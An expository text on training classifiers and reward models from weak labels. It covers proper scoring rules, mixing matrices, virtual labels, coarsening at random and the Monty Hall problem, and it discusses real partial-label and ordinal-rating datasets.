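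A left inverse exists when no column of $M$ is a linear combination of the others. If the columns are dependent, some nonzero vector $v$ satisfies $Mv = 0$. Because each column of $M$ sums to one, the entries of $v$ sum to zero. Adding a small multiple of $v$ to a distribution $q$ with no zeros gives a second distribution under which raters mark every set as often as they do under $q$. Any loss computed from the sets then has the same expected value under both distributions, whatever the report, so no such loss can be strictly proper.

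The captions that always list Ann are an example. If Ann's own faces come with each of the two possible captions half the time, her column is the average of the other two, so even knowing the matrix exactly doesn't help.

Van Rooyen and Williamson (2015), in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, call a process reconstructible if it has a left inverse. They consider raters who always include the truth and add each wrong answer independently with probability $\sigma$. With three answers, this process is reconstructible unless $\sigma = 1$, when every rater marks everything. They also show that the correction works for any loss, including those that don't score probabilities. Suppose the loss is zero-one, meaning 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for the right one, and raters mark {A, B} in the coin-flip example. The corrected loss is $0+1-1=0$ if the model answers A, also 0 if it answers B, and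 $1+1-0=2$ if it answers C. That is twice a loss that is 1 for answering outside the set and 0 for answering inside it. So with this marking process, a membership reward does select the answer most likely to be true.

Learning with the corrected loss takes more data. Van Rooyen and Williamson's upper bound on the error after $n$ examples is proportional to the largest absolute value of the corrected loss, divided by $\sqrt n$. In the example that value is 2 instead of 1, so the same guarantee takes four times as many examples. In their lower bounds, which apply to every learning method, $n$ such pairs are equivalent to $n/2$ full labels. They also derive a rule for spending a labelling budget, which is to buy the data with the lowest product of price and squared maximum absolute loss first. By that rule, these pairs are the better purchase only if each costs less than a quarter as much as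 a full label.

A designer can also apply the matrix to the report instead of the loss. A report $p$ about the answers implies a forecast $Mp$ of the sets that raters will mark, and any strictly proper loss can score this forecast against the marks. The optimum is at $Mp = Mq$, which implies $p = q$ if $M$ has a left inverse. In the coin-flip example, the forecast for {A, B} is $(p_A+p_B)/2$, and its log loss is $-\log(p_A+p_B)$ plus a constant. This is set likelihood, which is therefore proper for this marking process. *A Unified View of Forward and Backward Losses* (Bacaicoa-Barber and Cid-Sueiro, 2025) uses the term "forward losses" for losses that transform the report and "backward losses" for those that transform the loss. In its experiments, forward losses were consistently more accurate. But a backward loss can sometimes be proper when the designer knows only part of the matrix.

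### Unknown rates that cancel

Suppose the rater sometimes recognizes the true answer and marks it alone. Otherwise she adds one of the other two at random, as before. She adds one with probability $\alpha$ when A is true, $\beta$ when B is true and $\gamma$ when C is true, and the designer knows none of these rates. Let the loss be $L_A$ for the set {A} and $L_A + L_B - L_C$ for {A, B}, with the same pattern for the rest. When A is true, the average is

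$$(1-\alpha)L_A+\tfrac{\alpha}{2}(L_A+L_B-L_C)+\tfrac{\alpha}{2}(L_A+L_C-L_B)=L_A.$$

The rate $\alpha$ has cancelled, so the loss is proper whatever the three rates are, even if they vary from question to question. This is scenario E, the last of five that Cid-Sueiro analyses.

Set likelihood can be improper when the rates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ. Suppose A and B are each true half the time, and the rater always recognizes B but never A ($\beta = 0$, $\alpha = 1$). She marks {B} 50% of the time, {A, B} 25% and {A, C} 25%. Set likelihood is then highest at $(1/3, 2/3, 0)$ instead of the correct $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, because it splits the {A, B} marks between the two answers although A is true whenever she marks that set. Set likelihood would be proper if the rates were equal, a case of coarsening at random, where raters are equally likely to mark a given set whichever of its members is true.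 A forward loss could allow for unequal rates, but only if the designer knew them. The backward loss gives the correct report even if the designer doesn't know the rates.

Cid-Sueiro generalizes this. For each possible true answer, the designer lists a few basic marking processes. For A, these are "always mark {A}" and "mark {A, B} or {A, C} with equal probability". The ambiguity set of A contains every marking process that is a linear combination of those listed for A, which here means every choice of $\alpha$. The designer then seeks a loss whose average is $L_A$ under each basic process for A, $L_B$ under each one for B, and so on. Each basic process gives one equation, and the unknowns are the losses for the individual sets.

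If there are as many basic processes as possible sets, and none is a combination of the others, the equations have exactly one solution. Averages are linear, so a loss that averages to $L_A$ under both basic processes also averages to $L_A$ under every mixture of them. In matrix form, the solution is

$$\ell(p)=(V^\top)^{-1}U\,L(p),$$

where the columns of $V$ are the basic processes and $U$ is a table of zeros and ones that assigns each process to its answer. In scenario E there are six possible sets and hence six basic processes. Each answer needs at least one, which leaves three, and these account for the three unknown rates.

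### Virtual labels

The same solution has a simpler description in terms of labels. In an ordinary proper loss, $H(p) + H'(p)\cdot(e_y - p)$, the vector $e_y$ gives the true answer 1 and every other answer 0. Cid-Sueiro replaces it with a virtual label $\tilde y_S$ that depends only on the marked set:

$$\ell(p,S)=H(p)+H'(p)\cdot(\tilde y_S-p).$$

The virtual labels are the columns of the matrix $\tilde Y = U^\top V^{-1}$. In scenario E, the virtual label of {A} is (1, 0, 0) and that of {A, B} is (1, 1, −1). The second can't be a probability report, but only the average matters. With the frequencies from the coin-flip example,

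$$0.45\,(1,1,-1)+0.40\,(1,-1,1)+0.15\,(-1,1,1)=(0.7,\,0.2,\,0.1).$$

Cid-Sueiro also states the converse, that every proper loss on sets has this form. This holds except that a proper loss may also include terms that average to zero whichever answer is true. These terms can depend on the report in any way, because they never affect which report is best.

Frongillo and Kash derive the formula from convex analysis for a single known matrix $M$. The set frequencies $Mq$ are linear in the true probabilities $q$, so the average loss of a fixed report is too. The tangent argument for ordinary losses then applies unchanged, and a left inverse of $M$ converts each tangent into losses for the individual sets. They point out that the observation doesn't have to be a set. The argument also works for a wrong label or a star rating, provided its distribution is a linear function of the hidden distribution.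 *Unified Risk Analysis for Weakly Supervised Learning* uses a similar idea to bring fifteen kinds of imperfect labels into one framework.

For more than three answers, Cid-Sueiro, García-García and Santos-Rodríguez (2014), in *Consistency of Losses for Learning from Weak Labels*, give a virtual label that needs no matrix inversion. For a set of $k$ answers out of $c$, each member gets 1 and each answer outside the set gets

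$$-\frac{k-1}{c-k}.$$

This works if raters always include the truth, never mark all $c$ answers, and are equally likely to mark any two sets of the same size that contain the truth. They may mark larger sets for some true answers than for others, at rates the designer doesn't know. To see why, fix the true answer and the size of the set. A given wrong answer is in the set with probability $(k-1)/(c-1)$ and outside it with probability $(c-k)/(c-1)$, so its average virtual label is

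$$\frac{k-1}{c-1}-\frac{c-k}{c-1}\cdot\frac{k-1}{c-k}=0.$$

The formula also covers raters who rule out a single answer. With a hundred possible answers, the one crossed out gets a weight of −98 and each of the other 99 gets a weight of 1. With the log loss, a negative weight this large can leave the training loss without a lower bound. The rater must also be equally likely to cross out any wrong answer, which is a demanding assumption. A rater who looks for obviously wrong answers, for instance, would rarely cross out a plausible one. Wang, Niu and Sugiyama (2026) write in *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* that methods for ruled-out answers with guarantees of this kind have needed either uniform marking or some ordinary labels from which to estimate the matrix, and that these conditions often fail in practice.

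### Unknown rates that don't cancel

Scenario A in Cid-Sueiro's list is ordinary labelling, which has no rates to know. In scenarios B, C and D the rates matter, and no single loss is strictly proper for all values of those rates.

In scenario B, raters mark one answer, but at some unknown rate they mark a wrong one, chosen at random. Suppose they mark A 40% of the time and B and C 30% each. These marks could come from perfectly accurate raters on a question with those true probabilities, or from raters who are wrong 60% of the time on a question where A is always true.

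In scenario C, raters either mark the true answer or skip the question. For example, they might mark A on 30% of questions, mark B on 30% and skip 40%. If skipping is unrelated to the truth, A and B are each true half the time. If raters skip only when B is true, B is true 70% of the time. Training only on the marked questions would give B a probability of 50% in both cases.

In scenario D, the rater marks the true answer alone, with one other answer, or with both others. When A is true, these cases have probabilities $1-\alpha-\alpha^2$, $\alpha$ and $\alpha^2$. When B or C is true, $\beta$ or $\gamma$ replaces $\alpha$. The construction fails for the set {A, B, C}. For the average loss to equal $L_A$ at every $\alpha$, the loss on this set would have to equal $L_A$. By the same reasoning, it would also have to equal $L_B$ and $L_C$.

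In D, a statistician who first estimated how often raters mark each set could recover the true probabilities even when the rates are unknown, although Cid-Sueiro concludes that they can't be estimated accurately in B, C or D. The quantity $s = q_A\alpha$ can be computed from the pair frequencies as $r_{AB}+r_{AC}-r_{BC}$. The frequency of {A} alone is $r_A = q_A - s - s^2/q_A$, which gives a quadratic equation with only one positive solution for $q_A$. A loss can't recover $q_A$ this way, because its average is linear in the frequencies and the solution for $q_A$ is nonlinear. The recovery also requires the probability of marking all three answers to be exactly $\alpha^2$, a condition real raters are unlikely to satisfy.

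### The cost of a wrong matrix

Raters' marks alone are generally not enough to determine the matrix. Perelló-Nieto, Santos-Rodríguez and Cid-Sueiro (2017) note in *Adapting supervised classification algorithms to arbitrary weak label scenarios* that raters who always mark the truth are indistinguishable from raters who consistently swap the names of two answers. Requiring every set to contain the truth excludes that case but leaves others, such as a rater who prefers some wrong answers to others. The designer must either assume something about the matrix or collect some examples with known answers to estimate it.

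Cid-Sueiro works through an example of a wrong assumption. The designer uses the loss for scenario E, where the extra answer is random, but the raters actually behave like this:

| Marked set | A is true | B is true | C is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| {B} | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| {C} | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| {A, B} | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| {A, C} | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| {B, C} | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Every set contains the true answer, and the raters mark only that answer at least half the time. But when A is true and they add a second answer, they add B four times as often as C. With true probabilities (0.45, 0.15, 0.40), they mark {A} 22.5% of the time, {B} 7.5%, {C} 24%, {A, B} 22.5%, {A, C} 12.5% and {B, C} 11%. The average virtual label for A is $0.225+0.225+0.125-0.11=0.465$, and the same calculation gives 0.285 for B and 0.25 for C. The best report is therefore (0.465, 0.285, 0.25), which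 is nearly right about A but almost doubles B's probability and cuts C's from 40% to 25%.

In general, the average virtual label is $\tilde YMq$, so the average loss is

$$H(p)+H'(p)\cdot(\tilde YMq-p).$$

This is the average of an ordinary proper loss on a question whose true probabilities are $\tilde YMq$, so the optimum is $p^* = \tilde YMq$ and the error is

$$q-p^*=(I-\tilde YM)\,q.$$

The function $H$ doesn't appear in the error, so switching from the Brier score to the log score, or to any other strictly proper loss, leads to the same wrong report. More data only brings the model closer to that report.

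The formula gives the optimum only if $\tilde YMq$ is a probability distribution, a condition Cid-Sueiro doesn't mention. If A is always true in the example, the average virtual label is (1, 0.3, −0.3). The average Brier score is then lowest at the closest distribution, (0.85, 0.15, 0), while the average log loss falls without limit as the report for C approaches zero. The choice of loss therefore matters in such cases, which are most likely when the model should be nearly certain.

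The error formula also shows that a loss can handle exactly those matrices with $\tilde YM = I$. In scenario E, these are the matrices in the ambiguity sets. For B and C to have average virtual labels of zero when A is true, raters must never omit A and must add B and C equally often. In general, a matrix outside the ambiguity sets can also work, although Cid-Sueiro's paper claims that none does for any choice of basic processes. For example, two basic processes for B have the same average virtual label, so moving a little probability from one to the other within A's column leaves that column's average unchanged but can take the column outside A's ambiguity set.

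### Getting the order right without the probabilities

A model that only has to choose an answer doesn't need accurate probabilities. Cid-Sueiro, García-García and Santos-Rodríguez compare three guarantees. A proper loss leads to the true probabilities. A ranking-calibrated loss leads to scores that put the answers in the true order of probability, and a classification-calibrated loss guarantees only that the most probable answer gets the highest score. For backward losses built from a suitable ordinary loss, Cid-Sueiro and colleagues find that the second and third guarantees hold for exactly the same matrices, those with

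$$\tilde YM=\lambda I+\mathbf 1v^\top,\qquad \lambda>0,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones and $v$ can be any vector. In words, whichever answer is true, all the wrong answers must have the same average virtual label, and the true answer must exceed them by the same margin $\lambda$. Properness also requires the average for wrong answers to be zero.

The uncorrected sum of member losses meets the weaker condition in the coin-flip example. Its virtual label for {A, B} is (1, 1, 0). Adding 1 to every entry of the corrected label (1, 1, −1) gives (2, 2, 0), which is twice the uncorrected label. Adding the same constant to every answer doesn't change their order, so the report (0.425, 0.30, 0.275) ranks them correctly. The shift also removes the negative weights. Perelló-Nieto and colleagues use this kind of shift to obtain losses that are easier to minimize but not proper.

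The uncorrected sum ranks correctly for other marking processes too. Suppose raters include the true answer with probability $\alpha$ and each wrong answer independently with probability $\beta$. Answer $y$ is then in the set with probability

$$\beta+(\alpha-\beta)\,q_y,$$

which rises with $q_y$ as long as $\alpha > \beta$. The designer needs to know only that raters include the truth more often than any given wrong answer. The reported probabilities are proportional to this expression, so they are too close to equal whenever $\beta$ is above zero. A designer who does know the rates can undo the flattening after training. In the coin-flip example, each reported probability is $(1+q_y)/4$, so multiplying 0.425 by four and subtracting one gives back 0.7.

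With the biased raters in the table, the report doesn't even rank the answers correctly. It puts B ahead of C, although C's true probability is 40% and B's is 15%. It still ranks A first, so the model would choose correctly on that question. But if the true probabilities of A, B and C are (0.05, 0.45, 0.50), the optimum is (0.095, 0.465, 0.44), and the model would choose B instead of C.

Some wrong matrices never change the decision, although the 2012 paper argued that every one does for some true probabilities. Suppose the designer treats single marks as certain, but raters pick one of the two wrong answers at random 30% of the time. Then $p^* = 0.55q + 0.15$, so the report for (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) is (0.535, 0.26, 0.205). The probabilities are wrong, but the order is right for every $q$, as the later condition implies.

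Perelló-Nieto and colleagues tested several of these losses on 31 datasets with 3 to 20 possible answers, replacing the true labels with artificial marks generated with five kinds of mixing matrix. When the marks were very noisy, the loss that used the known matrix had the lowest error rate of the methods that learned from marks. Two methods that didn't use the matrix came next, with statistically indistinguishable error rates (p = 0.31): training on the marked sets without correction, and the virtual labels for sets of equal size. The infimum loss did worst.

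The tie is less surprising given that an error rate depends only on which answer the model ranks first. The uncorrected loss is enough to get the top answer right under several marking processes, and accuracy doesn't measure how far the model's probabilities are from the truth.

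## How raters choose the sets, and why it matters

Set likelihood, the logarithm of the total probability on the marked set, can be computed without a mixing matrix. This makes it attractive when nobody knows how raters choose their sets, but it is proper only for some marking processes. One sufficient condition is coarsening at random, which means that, on a given question, raters are equally likely to mark a set whichever of its members is true. Each set's row in the mixing matrix then has the same number for every member of the set and zero for every other answer.

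### The Monty Hall problem

A game show contestant picks door A out of three doors that are equally likely to hide a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens door B to reveal a goat and offers a switch to door C. In effect, he has marked the set {A, C}. Switching can help even though A and C started out equally likely, because the host's choice of which door to open depends on where the prize is.

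But the host never opens the contestant's door. If the prize is behind C, he has to open B. If it is behind A, he can open B or C, and we assume he chooses by flipping a coin. He therefore marks {A, C} with probability 1 when the prize is behind C and 1/2 when it is behind A, so the prize is twice as likely to be behind C, and switching wins two times out of three.

Jaeger (2005), in *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference*, compares this with a game where the host opens a door before hearing the contestant's choice, flipping a coin to choose between the two doors without the prize. He then marks {A, C} with probability 1/2 whether the prize is behind A or C, so switching makes no difference. The contestant sees the same open door in both games, but the host chose it differently.

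In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern ask when it is right to condition on the set, which means ruling out the answers outside it and rescaling the probabilities of the rest to sum to one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer $y$ after raters mark $S$ is proportional to $q_y \Pr(S \mid y)$. Conditioning is therefore right exactly when $\Pr(S \mid y)$ is the same for every $y$ in $S$, so that it cancels. This condition is called coarsening at random.

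In the original game, no strategy the host could follow satisfies the condition. If he always opened B when the prize was behind A, conditioning would be right whenever he opened B. But he would then open C only when the prize was behind B, so when he opened C the contestant would be certain to win by switching. Grünwald and Halpern prove that if there are only two possible sets and they overlap, the condition can hold only when the truth is always in the overlap or never in it. The condition is guaranteed to hold only if none of the possible sets overlap.

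### Why set likelihood is proper under this condition

Under coarsening at random, raters mark a set $S$ with the same probability $c_S$ whichever of its members is true. They always mark a set that contains the true answer, so for each answer $y$, the values of $c_S$ over all sets containing $y$ add up to one.

Write $q(S)$ for the total true probability of the answers in $S$, and $p(S)$ for the total that a report gives them. Raters mark $S$ with frequency $r_S = c_S\,q(S)$, and the report implies the forecast $f_S = c_S\,p(S)$. For any report, these forecasts sum to one:

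$$\sum_S c_S\,p(S)=\sum_y p_y\sum_{S\ni y}c_S=\sum_y p_y=1.$$

The average loss under set likelihood is

$$-\sum_S r_S\log p(S)=-\sum_S r_S\log f_S+\sum_S r_S\log c_S.$$

The last term doesn't depend on the report. The term before it is the average log loss of the forecast $f$ when sets occur with frequencies $r$, which is lowest when $f = r$ by Gibbs' inequality. The true probabilities give $f = r$, so set likelihood is proper. The designer doesn't need to know $c_S$, which can differ from question to question.

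Any other report with $p(S)=q(S)$ for every set that raters mark does equally well. So set likelihood is strictly proper exactly when the total probabilities of these sets determine each answer's probability. They do for the rater who adds one wrong answer by a coin flip, because that rater's mixing matrix has a left inverse. If B and C always appear together, the totals determine their combined probability but not each one's share. Strict propriety requires at least as many different sets as there are answers.

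### "Proper partial labels"

In *Learning with Proper Partial Labels*, Wu, Lv and Sugiyama (2021) use "proper" to describe the marking process instead of the loss. They call partial labels proper if the probability of marking $S$, given the input $x$ and the truth $y$, is some function $C(x,S)$ when $y$ is in $S$ and zero otherwise. $C(x,S)$ is the $c_S$ of the proof, so this is coarsening at random with the added requirement that the set always contains the truth. They also prove that this definition is equivalent to conditioning on the set containing the truth. Because $C$ can depend on $x$, raters can mark larger sets for blurry photographs than for sharp ones.

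Several standard assumptions are special cases. With $K$ possible answers, they are:

| Marking process | Probability of a set that contains the truth |
|---|---|
| Uniform sampling: every set with the truth in it, except the full list, is equally likely | $1/(2^{K-1}-1)$ |
| Raters rule out one wrong answer, chosen at random | $1/(K-1)$ |
| Raters mark $k$ answers with probability $Q_k$, and choose the wrong ones at random | $Q_k/\binom{K-1}{k-1}$ |

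None of these probabilities depends on which member of the set is true. Wu and colleagues train by weighting the loss of each member by the model's current probability for it, rescaled within the set. With the log loss, if the weights are always up to date, the resulting step is

$$\sum_{j\in S}\frac{p_j}{p(S)}\nabla\log p_j=\frac{\nabla p(S)}{p(S)}=\nabla\log p(S),$$

which is the step that set likelihood would take.

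*Provably Consistent Partial-Label Learning* (2020) introduced the uniform sampling model and described a way to produce such data. Software draws a set at random, and a rater says whether it contains the right answer. The sets that get a "yes" follow the first row of the table. Uniform sampling remains a common assumption, and *Amortized Variational Inference for Partial-Label Learning* (2025) builds it into a newer method. In *Risk-Consistent Multiclass Learning from Random Label-Subset Membership Queries*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) fix the size of the random set and also use the "no" answers, since a "no" means the right answer is among the remaining ones. They have tested this only with simulated raters who never make mistakes.

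Both designs follow a recipe that Grünwald and Halpern call CARgen. Someone divides the possible answers into groups without using the true answer, and the rater says which group contains it. If the rater's reports are accurate, they always satisfy coarsening at random.

The coin-flip rater satisfies the condition too, but not through this recipe, because the three pairs overlap and can't be split into separate groups. Gill and Grünwald (2008), in *An Algorithmic and a Geometric Characterization of Coarsening at Random*, point out that a biased coin can break the condition. If the rater always marks a pair, only a fair coin works. Suppose she adds B with probability $a$ when A is true. She must then add A with probability $a$ when B is true, or {A, B} would favour one of them. In either case she adds C with probability $1-a$, so when C is true she must add A and B with probability $1-a$ each.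 These two probabilities must sum to one, so $a = 1/2$. Gill and Grünwald expect processes that satisfy the condition without following the CARgen recipe to be very rare in practice. The condition is therefore plausible when software picks the question at random, but doubtful when raters pick the set themselves.

### Certainty in an answer that is usually wrong

Suppose classes 0, 1 and 2 are equally likely. The rater marks {0, 1} when 0 is true, {1, 2} when 2 is true, and either set with equal chance when 1 is true. Each set then appears half the time, and training maximizes

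$$\tfrac12\log(p_0+p_1)+\tfrac12\log(p_1+p_2).$$

Neither sum can exceed one, and the report (0, 1, 0) makes both equal to one. Its average loss is zero, compared with 0.41 for the true probabilities. Set likelihood therefore favours complete certainty in class 1, even though that class is correct only a third of the time.

This is the Monty Hall problem with class 1 as the contestant's door. A model trained by set likelihood on thousands of shows, without ever seeing where the prize was, would predict that the contestant's first pick is always right. A contestant who relied on it would stay, although switching wins twice as often. The mixing matrix is the same as for the captions that always list Ann, so no other loss on the sets could be strictly proper either, but set likelihood has the further fault of favoring a wrong answer over the true one.

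The failure is worse if class 1 is never true and classes 0 and 2 are each true half the time. The marks are the same as before, so the model again puts all its probability on class 1. Conditioning on the set gives the right answer every time, because each set has only one member that could be true. Jaeger distinguishes a weak version of coarsening at random, which ignores answers with zero probability, from a strong version, which includes them. The weak version holds here and is enough for conditioning. The proof for set likelihood needs the strong version, because it requires the values of $c_S$ to add up to one for every answer that could have positive probability in a report.

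Collecting more marks wouldn't reveal the problem, because raters would also produce half {0, 1} and half {1, 2} if class 1 were always true and they added one of the others by a coin flip. Gill, van der Laan and Robins proved in 1997 that any frequencies of marked sets are compatible with coarsening at random. This follows from set likelihood. At its optimum $p$, for each answer with positive probability, the values $r_S/p(S)$ sum to one over the sets containing that answer. For every other answer, they sum to at most one. These values can therefore serve as the $c_S$ of raters who satisfy the condition, with any remainder assigned to sets that never appear. Narrower assumptions can be checked. For example, under uniform sampling with ten classes, sets would have about 5.5 members on average.

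The condition matters much less when the input leaves no doubt about the answer. If every marked set includes the true answer, a model that assigns it 100% has zero loss, however the raters chose the other members. A wrong answer can do as well only if it also appears in every set. Most photographs of cats are easy to recognize, so a model can reach high accuracy on them even if the raters violate the condition. Its probabilities may still be wrong on the ambiguous photographs.

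### Sets marked by real people

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. For *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, label CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Ten workers saw each image and could tick several classes. On average, each worker ticked about 1.4 classes per image.

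The resulting dataset, PLCIFAR10, comes in two versions. The first includes every class that any worker ticked for an image. Its sets average 4.87 classes and omit the true class 0.13% of the time. The second keeps the largest set that any single worker marked for the image. Its sets average 3.49 classes but omit the true class 17.56% of the time. In both versions, some wrong classes accompany a given true class much more often than others, so neither uniform sampling nor a constant rate of adding wrong classes fits the data.

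Wang, Wu and colleagues then compared more than twenty training methods. PRODEN, which uses the weighting described above, reached 86% accuracy on the combined sets and 75% on the single-worker sets. Several weaker methods did better on the single-worker sets than on the combined ones, probably because the single-worker sets are smaller. The comparison suggests that accuracy falls when sets leave out the true label, but it doesn't isolate the effect of biased choices, because the study had no control with random sets of the same size. The method from *Provably Consistent Partial-Label Learning* that amounts to set likelihood reached 81% on the combined sets. Since it has the same optimum as PRODEN in theory, training details evidently change accuracy by several points too.

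The marking process can even affect how to choose between trained models. One of Wang, Wu and colleagues' selection criteria estimates a model's accuracy from the sets. If the model's top answer is in the set, the model gets credit equal to that answer's share of the set's total probability. The estimate is right if the raters coarsen at random and the model's probabilities are accurate. On the single-worker sets, one method reached 43% accuracy when tuned with this estimate, and 70% when tuned by counting how often the top answer was in the set.

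*CLImage* (Wang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) provides a controlled comparison for ruled-out answers. Workers saw an image with four classes drawn at random and were asked to choose one that did not fit. Three workers labelled each image, each with a new draw of four. If a worker had chosen at random among the wrong classes, the labels would have followed the uniform process in the table.

On CIFAR-10, the workers ruled out the true class 3.93% of the time. Their choices were fairly balanced across classes overall. *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (2026) puts the imbalance ratio at about 1.56. But the choices depended on the true class. Workers generally preferred to rule out airplanes and cars, but when the image showed a vehicle, they preferred to rule out animals.

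The table gives test accuracy for the same network trained on different labels, with one class ruled out per image. The twenty-class task uses the broader categories from CIFAR-100, a related collection.

| Training labels and loss | Ten classes | Twenty classes |
|---|---|---|
| True classes | 82.8% | 63.8% |
| Random ruled-out classes, set likelihood | 64.2% | 21.5% |
| Human ruled-out classes, set likelihood | 34.8% | 8.0% |
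| Human ruled-out classes, forward loss with the measured matrix | 38.1% | 20.3% |

Replacing random labels with human ones lowered accuracy by 29 points on ten classes. Wang, Mai and colleagues attribute most of this drop to the workers' errors. When they removed the wrong labels, accuracy approached the level for random labels, and when they added random errors to the random labels, accuracy fell by about as much as it had with human labels. When they drew new labels from the measured matrix, so that the labels no longer depended on the particular image, accuracy changed by less than four points for every method. Bias mainly made some methods overfit more.

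An error rate of 4% sounds too small to do so much damage. But with ten classes, a perfectly random worker rules out each wrong class only 11% of the time, and what identifies the true class is that nobody ever rules it out. With the human error rate, the contrast is between 4% for the true class and an average of 10.7% for the others. Set likelihood also treats every ruled-out class as certainly wrong. Suppose the class of an image is beyond doubt, workers rule it out with probability $e$, and they divide their other choices evenly. Minimizing the average loss then gives the true class a probability of

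$$1-(K-1)e,$$

as long as this is above $1/K$. That is 65% for the ten-class data and 47% for the twenty-class data, where workers made errors 2.80% of the time. The true class still comes first, but the model is far less confident than it should be, even with unlimited data.

On twenty classes, using the measured matrix recovered nearly all the accuracy lost with human labels. The matrix contains both the workers' errors and their preferences, so this result doesn't show which mattered. Measuring the matrix also required the true labels. These experiments report accuracy on mostly clear photographs, so they can't show how much biased choices distort the probabilities on unclear ones.

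Bias can do more damage when datasets with different levels of detail are merged. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Arbor*, give the example of one dataset that labels some images "container ship" and another that uses only "cargo ship". Bulk carriers appear only in the second. The label "cargo ship" then marks a set containing both types, but raters always use it for bulk carriers and only sometimes for container ships. Suppose a blurry image is equally likely to show either type, and container ships get their specific label 10% of the time. Such images are labeled "container ship" 5% of the time and "cargo ship" 95% of the time. The likelihood of the "cargo ship" label is the same however the model splits probability between the two types, but the likelihood of the "container ship" label rises with the probability given to container ships. Maximizing set likelihood therefore gives "container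 ship" a probability of 1.

Mohammad and Younis simulated such a merger on datasets of cars, birds and aircraft, with 90% of labels coarse and some classes never named. For images from the unnamed classes, the best available prediction was the broader category. Seven standard classifiers predicted that category at most 17% of the time, and usually named a specific type instead. A method that models how labels become coarse predicted it 76–85% of the time, but the method had to assume that classes within a category are equally common.

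### Ruling out what looks implausible

A rater who is free to choose will probably cross out the answer that looks least plausible. Suppose A, B and C have true probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and they look plausible in that order. The rater never crosses out the true answer, and she crosses out the less plausible of the two wrong ones. She therefore marks {A, B} when A or B is true and {A, C} when C is true. Because A is in every set, a model trained to maximize set likelihood gives A 100% probability, although A is wrong 40% of the time. Like the contestant's door in the Monty Hall problem, A is never eliminated, whether or not it is true, but training on set likelihood counts its presence in the set as evidence for it.

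A rater who can't recognize the truth when it looks implausible will sometimes leave it out of the set. In the same example, she might cross out C every time. The model would then give C zero probability, although C is right one time in ten, and the marks wouldn't show how to divide the probability between A and B.

Similar answers also tend to stay in the set together. A worker who sees a cat will cross out a truck before a dog, so the marks separate animals from vehicles well and cats from dogs poorly. *CLImage* limits this tendency by drawing four classes at random, so with ten classes a worker can cross out trucks on at most 40% of cat images. Drawing the whole question at random, as Su and colleagues do, removes the rater's choice, but she may still answer "no" about a set that contains the true answer if that answer looks implausible to her.

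## Coarse ratings and other feedback that leaves the probabilities undetermined

A rating on a short scale also marks a set. Suppose an essay's quality is a whole number from 0 to 10, and a rater can mark it only as low (0–4), middle (5–7) or high (8–10). The three sets of scores don't overlap, so raters who apply the scale correctly coarsen at random, and set likelihood is proper. But it isn't strictly proper, because no mark distinguishes a 5 from a 7.

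### What a short scale determines

Suppose half the essays get a middle mark and half get a high one. If every middle essay is a 5 and every high one an 8, the mean quality is 6.5. If every middle essay is a 7 and every high one a 10, it is 8.5. More ratings would confirm the even split but would not narrow this range. The ratings do determine that an essay has a 50% probability of being at least an 8, but the probability that it is at least a 9 could be anything from 0 to 50%.

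A designer can therefore score forecasts of the marks, or of reaching each threshold between marks. The ranked probability score does the latter. If $P_k$ is the reported probability that the mark $y$ will be above level $k$, the loss is

$$\sum_k \big(P_k-\mathbf 1[y>k]\big)^2,$$

where $\mathbf 1[y>k]$ is 1 if the mark is above $k$ and 0 otherwise. Each term is a Brier loss for a yes/no event, so its average is lowest at the true probability of passing that threshold. Those probabilities determine the probability of every mark, so the score is strictly proper for forecasts of marks. If an essay gets a high mark, a forecaster who was certain of "middle" loses 1 and one who was certain of "low" loses 2. The ordinary Brier score over the three marks penalizes both equally.

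*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the log loss at each threshold to train a reward model, which scores replies so that the scores can be used to train another model. A language model sorted users' follow-up messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, into four ordered categories: rejecting the reply, correcting an error, engaging with it and expressing satisfaction. The reward is the average category number, from 1 to 4, that the reward model predicts.

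Peng and colleagues chose this loss partly because it doesn't treat the steps between categories as equal, but averaging the category numbers does. A reply that always leads to engagement averages 3, as does one that half the users correct and half praise. Whether the two are equally good depends on how much harm the errors do, which the categories don't record.

### Cut-offs and ties

Raters also draw the boundaries between marks in different places. Statisticians often model this with a hidden score $s$ for each item and a cut-off $\zeta_k$ at the top of each level:

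$$\Pr(y\le k)=\sigma(\zeta_k-s),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Adding the same number to every score and every cut-off leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the designer can't tell from the ratings whether the raters are strict or the essays are poor. Suppose one rater gives high marks to 50% of one pile of essays, and another gives high marks to 80% of a different pile. The second pile may be better, or the second rater may be more lenient. If both raters mark some of the same essays, the designer can estimate how far apart their cut-offs are, but not where either cut-off lies on the scale from 0 to 10.

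*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to comparisons. Raters saw two replies and chose one of seven levels, from −3 (the first is significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). The hidden score is the difference between the two replies' rewards, so a constant added to every reward cancels out. The most successful version also makes the cut-offs symmetric around zero.

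The size of the rewards can still be a problem. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a model puts every training example between the right cut-offs, multiplying all its rewards and cut-offs by the same number above one lowers the loss. Training then has no finite optimum, so they add a penalty on large cut-offs to stop the growth. The designer's choice of penalty therefore helps set the size of the rewards.

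In one test, they moved labels by one level to imitate raters with the wrong cut-offs. Even when they did this to every label, average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two replies, stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original labels. They attribute this to the learned cut-offs, which can adjust to compensate for the shift. The result is encouraging for a designer who needs only the order of the replies, but it gives no assurance about the strength of the preferences, which the benchmark doesn't test.

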